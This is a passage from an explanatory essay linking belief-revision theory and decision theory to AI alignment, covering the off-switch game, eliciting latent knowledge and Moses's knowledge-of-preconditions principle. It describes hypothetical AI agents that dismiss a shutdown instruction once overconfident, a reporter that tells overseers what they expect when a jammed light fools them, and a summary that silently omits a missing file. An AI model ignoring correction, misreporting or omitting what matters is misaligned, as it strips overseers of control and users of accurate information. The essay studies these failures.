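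The argument assumes that conditioning is a rational way to learn, that learning does not change how much the agent values each world, that Å keeps its meaning, and that the thesis holds both before and after the agent learns something. Critics have challenged most of this:

- Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that what counts as good may depend partly on the agent's state of mind. If so, Å can express a different proposition after the agent learns something.
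- Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, object to a condition in Lewis's argument called Invariance. As *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* explains, this condition says that how desirable something is does not depend on whether it is true. Stefánsson and Bradley show that Invariance conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis was using.
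- *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* suggests using a causal decision theory, which values an act by its effects and not by what it indicates. Philosophers disagree about whether this helps. It also suggests that the refutation may apply only to extremely idealised agents.
- Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's own commitments imply that one of the proof's essential assumptions is false.

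Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, accepts the proof but thinks neither side needs the thesis. A rational agent should desire something to the degree that it expects that thing to be good, which is consistent with decision theory. In the example, the agent should ask how good things are likely to be *if the alarm stays on*, and the answer is 1/2 both before and after.

John Collins also published a version of the theorem for belief revision in 1988, according to *Desire Expectation Invariance*. The Darwiche–Pearl postulate C2 leads to a similar conflict. Suppose an agent judges whether it wants the alarm on by what it would believe after revising by "the alarm is on". It then learns "the alarm is off, but it would be good if it were on". By C2, learning this doesn't change what it would believe after revising by "the alarm is on", so it doesn't change what the agent wants.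 But the agent now believes that having the alarm on would be good. This may be another reason to doubt C2, which also made an agent discard good information in the example of the parcel on the step.

Broome's reply allows for a connection between desire and belief, but it doesn't show that every agent with accurate beliefs has good desires. A burglar can understand perfectly what a homeowner wants and still rob the house. If developers want an AI to act on its beliefs about people's wishes, they have to give it that aim.

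### When an agent has nothing left to learn

Suppose they succeed, and the AI wants whatever its owner wants but is unsure what that is. It might then have a reason to accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). For example, a home assistant might think an action has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to its owner, and would otherwise be worth −10. The owner knows which value is right and can switch the assistant off before it acts, for a result of 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Letting the owner decide has an expected value of 6, because the owner will prevent the action if it is bad.

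When p is at least 1/2, the benefit of letting the owner decide is 10 × (1 − p). At p = 0.99, it is only 0.1, so even a small delay or a small chance of the owner making a mistake is enough reason not to wait. An agent that defers only to learn will stop deferring when it thinks it has nothing important left to learn, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the problem of fully updated deference.

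This would be harmless if the agent had learned the owner's wishes correctly. But its starting assumptions may leave out what the owner wants, and then further evidence can make it confident in the wrong answer. It may then dismiss the owner's attempt to switch it off as a mistake. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that such an agent can ignore a shutdown instruction if its designers made errors in its model of people's wishes.

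A defender can reply that a sensible agent should never become so certain, and should also learn that people want to be able to switch it off. Both would help, but they depend on the same learning process that may have gone wrong. A more dependable agent would accept correction even when it expected the correction to be a mistake. This willingness is a value or a fixed constraint, since no evidence about the owner's other wishes would produce it.

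### Revising norms and preferences

One could instead apply the rules of belief revision directly to norms and preferences. The idea is as old as AGM, since Alchourrón and Makinson started with legal codes. In *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules* (2016), Guido Boella, Gabriella Pigozzi and Leendert van der Torre replaced sentences with rules such as "if the door is open at night, wake the owner". They found that results about belief bases generally carry over to sets of rules, but the theory of closed belief sets is much harder to carry over.

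Preferences raise the problem of minimal change again. Suppose a security assistant prefers waking the owner to calling a guard, and calling a guard to doing nothing. The owner says, "I'd rather you did nothing than wake me." The assistant could move "do nothing" to the top of its ranking or "wake the owner" to the bottom. Either change reverses two of its three comparisons, and reversing only one would make its preferences circular. But in the next break-in, the assistant will do nothing if it made the first change and call a guard if it made the second. Hansson's *Changes in Preference* (1995) handles such cases by adding an input that specifies which alternatives to move.

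These methods can keep an agent's norms and preferences consistent as people change them. They do not determine whose instructions the agent should accept, or whether the resulting preferences are good.

### Getting an AI to report what it believes

Even a system with accurate beliefs may not report them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described one reason in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI guards a diamond that people can see only through a camera. The door with the indicator light works just as well. Suppose a network learns to predict what colour the light will be. To do this well, it may have to represent whether the door is locked and whether the light has jammed. Developers then train it to answer "Is the door locked?", using cases where they are confident of the answer. It could learn either of these policies:

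- Report what it represents about the door.
- Predict what a person looking at the light would say.

Both policies give the same answers in every case that people judge correctly. They differ when the light has jammed and people are fooled, which is when an honest report would be most useful. The training data cannot favour the first policy, because developers do not know the right answers in those cases.

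Despite its name, the problem doesn't require a concept of knowledge, because developers would want the network to report what it represents about the door even if the representation were false.

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Because the training data distinguish facts from claims, people can ask the Predictor whether the door is locked rather than what someone would say about it. The Explainer also has to state its reasons in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns each a probability that affects the final answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network might have beliefs it cannot put into words, and might use these to distort its answers. They argue that the safety theorem still applies, because serious harm would require a coordinated pattern of distortions. That argument does not protect someone who receives a single false answer about a lock.

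Another approach is to look for beliefs inside the network. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, to some degree, before researchers call it a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is generally correct on matters where the model should be well informed.
- **Coherence:** if it marks "the door is locked" as true, it marks "the door is not locked" as false.
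- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when deciding what to say or do.

Coherence is an obstacle because, as Levinstein and Herrmann found in earlier work, probes trained to detect a model's beliefs could fail on simple negations. Use matters because a probe can pick up a pattern that doesn't influence the model's answers. The accuracy condition brings truth back into the theory, but only to help researchers identify beliefs, so a particular belief can still be false.

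A report can also mislead by omission. Suppose a user asks a model to summarise ten files, but one is missing. The model summarises the other nine and doesn't mention the missing file.

The model correctly believes that the file is missing, and it has said nothing false about it. The user could ask whether anything went wrong, but would have to suspect a problem first. The user needs the model to be honest in a demanding sense, which includes volunteering information that matters. To do this, the model needs some idea of what matters to the user, so this kind of honesty depends partly on values.

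### What a guarantee requires

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses 2016) gives the example of a bank that requires its cash machines to pay out only if the customer has enough money. If a machine loses its connection to the bank, it must not pay Alice when she asks for cash, even though she has plenty of money. The machine would be in the same state if she had none, so a machine that paid her now would also pay her then and break the rule.

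Moses generalises this as the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. An agent's *local state* is the information it can use when choosing what to do. The agent *knows* p if p is true in every possible situation where it would have the same local state. The principle says that if an agent takes an action only when p is true, it takes that action only when it knows p. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the agent acts without knowing p.
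2. Then there is a possible situation where it has the same local state and p is false.
3. Its local state determines whether it acts, so it acts in that situation too.
4. It therefore sometimes acts when p is false.

The third step requires what Moses calls a "conscious action", which means only that the local state settles whether the agent acts.

A true belief is not enough to guarantee that a system will always obey a rule. Imagine a robot that may leave a house only if the door is locked, and that can check the lock only by looking at an indicator light, which is green when the door is locked. If the light can jam on green, the robot can guarantee that it obeys the rule only by never leaving. The robot may follow every postulate of belief revision, and its belief that the door is locked may be true, but if the light is jammed, it would hold the same belief with the door unlocked.

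This is the strongest case for bringing knowledge back in, though this kind of knowledge demands little. By Moses's definition, even a lamp switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp is not lit. The agent itself needs no concept of knowledge. The designer could avoid the word by requiring that the agent act only in states that never occur when p is false, but this requirement restates Moses's definition, and the agent's belief set doesn't show whether the agent meets it. The designer also has to decide which situations are possible. If the designer forgets that lights can jam, the robot will count as knowing that the door is locked when it may not be.

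### Rules that allow some failures

Most AI systems can at best obey a rule with high probability. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) ask what an agent that does so must believe when it acts. In their example, Alice and Bob should fire at the same time, and when Alice fires, the probability that Bob does too must be at least 0.95. Each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice sends Bob two messages, and he fires if he receives at least one, which has a probability of 0.99. He replies "yes" or "no" to tell her whether he will fire, but she fires whatever his reply is, even if it gets lost.

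| What Alice hears | Probability | Her credence that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

Alice and Bob satisfy the rule, even though Alice occasionally fires when she is certain that Bob will not. Her average credence is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is also the probability that Bob fires. Zamir and Moses prove that these two values are always equal if, given the agent's local state, whether the condition holds is independent of whether the agent acts.

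An agent that satisfies a strict rule must usually be confident when it acts. If the rule's condition holds with probability at least 1 − δε when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent's credence in the condition is at least 1 − ε. For example, if a rule allows 1% failures, the agent must have a credence of at least 0.9 in at least 90% of the cases where it acts. Zamir and Moses call this "probably approximately knowing". But the agent's credence may rarely reach the rule's own threshold. They construct systems in which an agent satisfies a 95% rule although its credence is just below 0.95 in 99% of cases.

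In these theorems, the agent's credences are the system's actual probabilities, conditioned on what the agent has observed. A real AI, however, can be 99% confident in claims that are true only half the time. A designer can therefore use the result to work out how much information an agent needs, but the agent may be confident without having it.

Small risks also add up. Suppose a guardrail releases 1,000 answers, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, even if the Predictor estimated every risk correctly. Bengio and colleagues recognise that limiting the risk of each answer doesn't ensure an acceptable total risk, and they make it a separate assumption that the total is acceptable.
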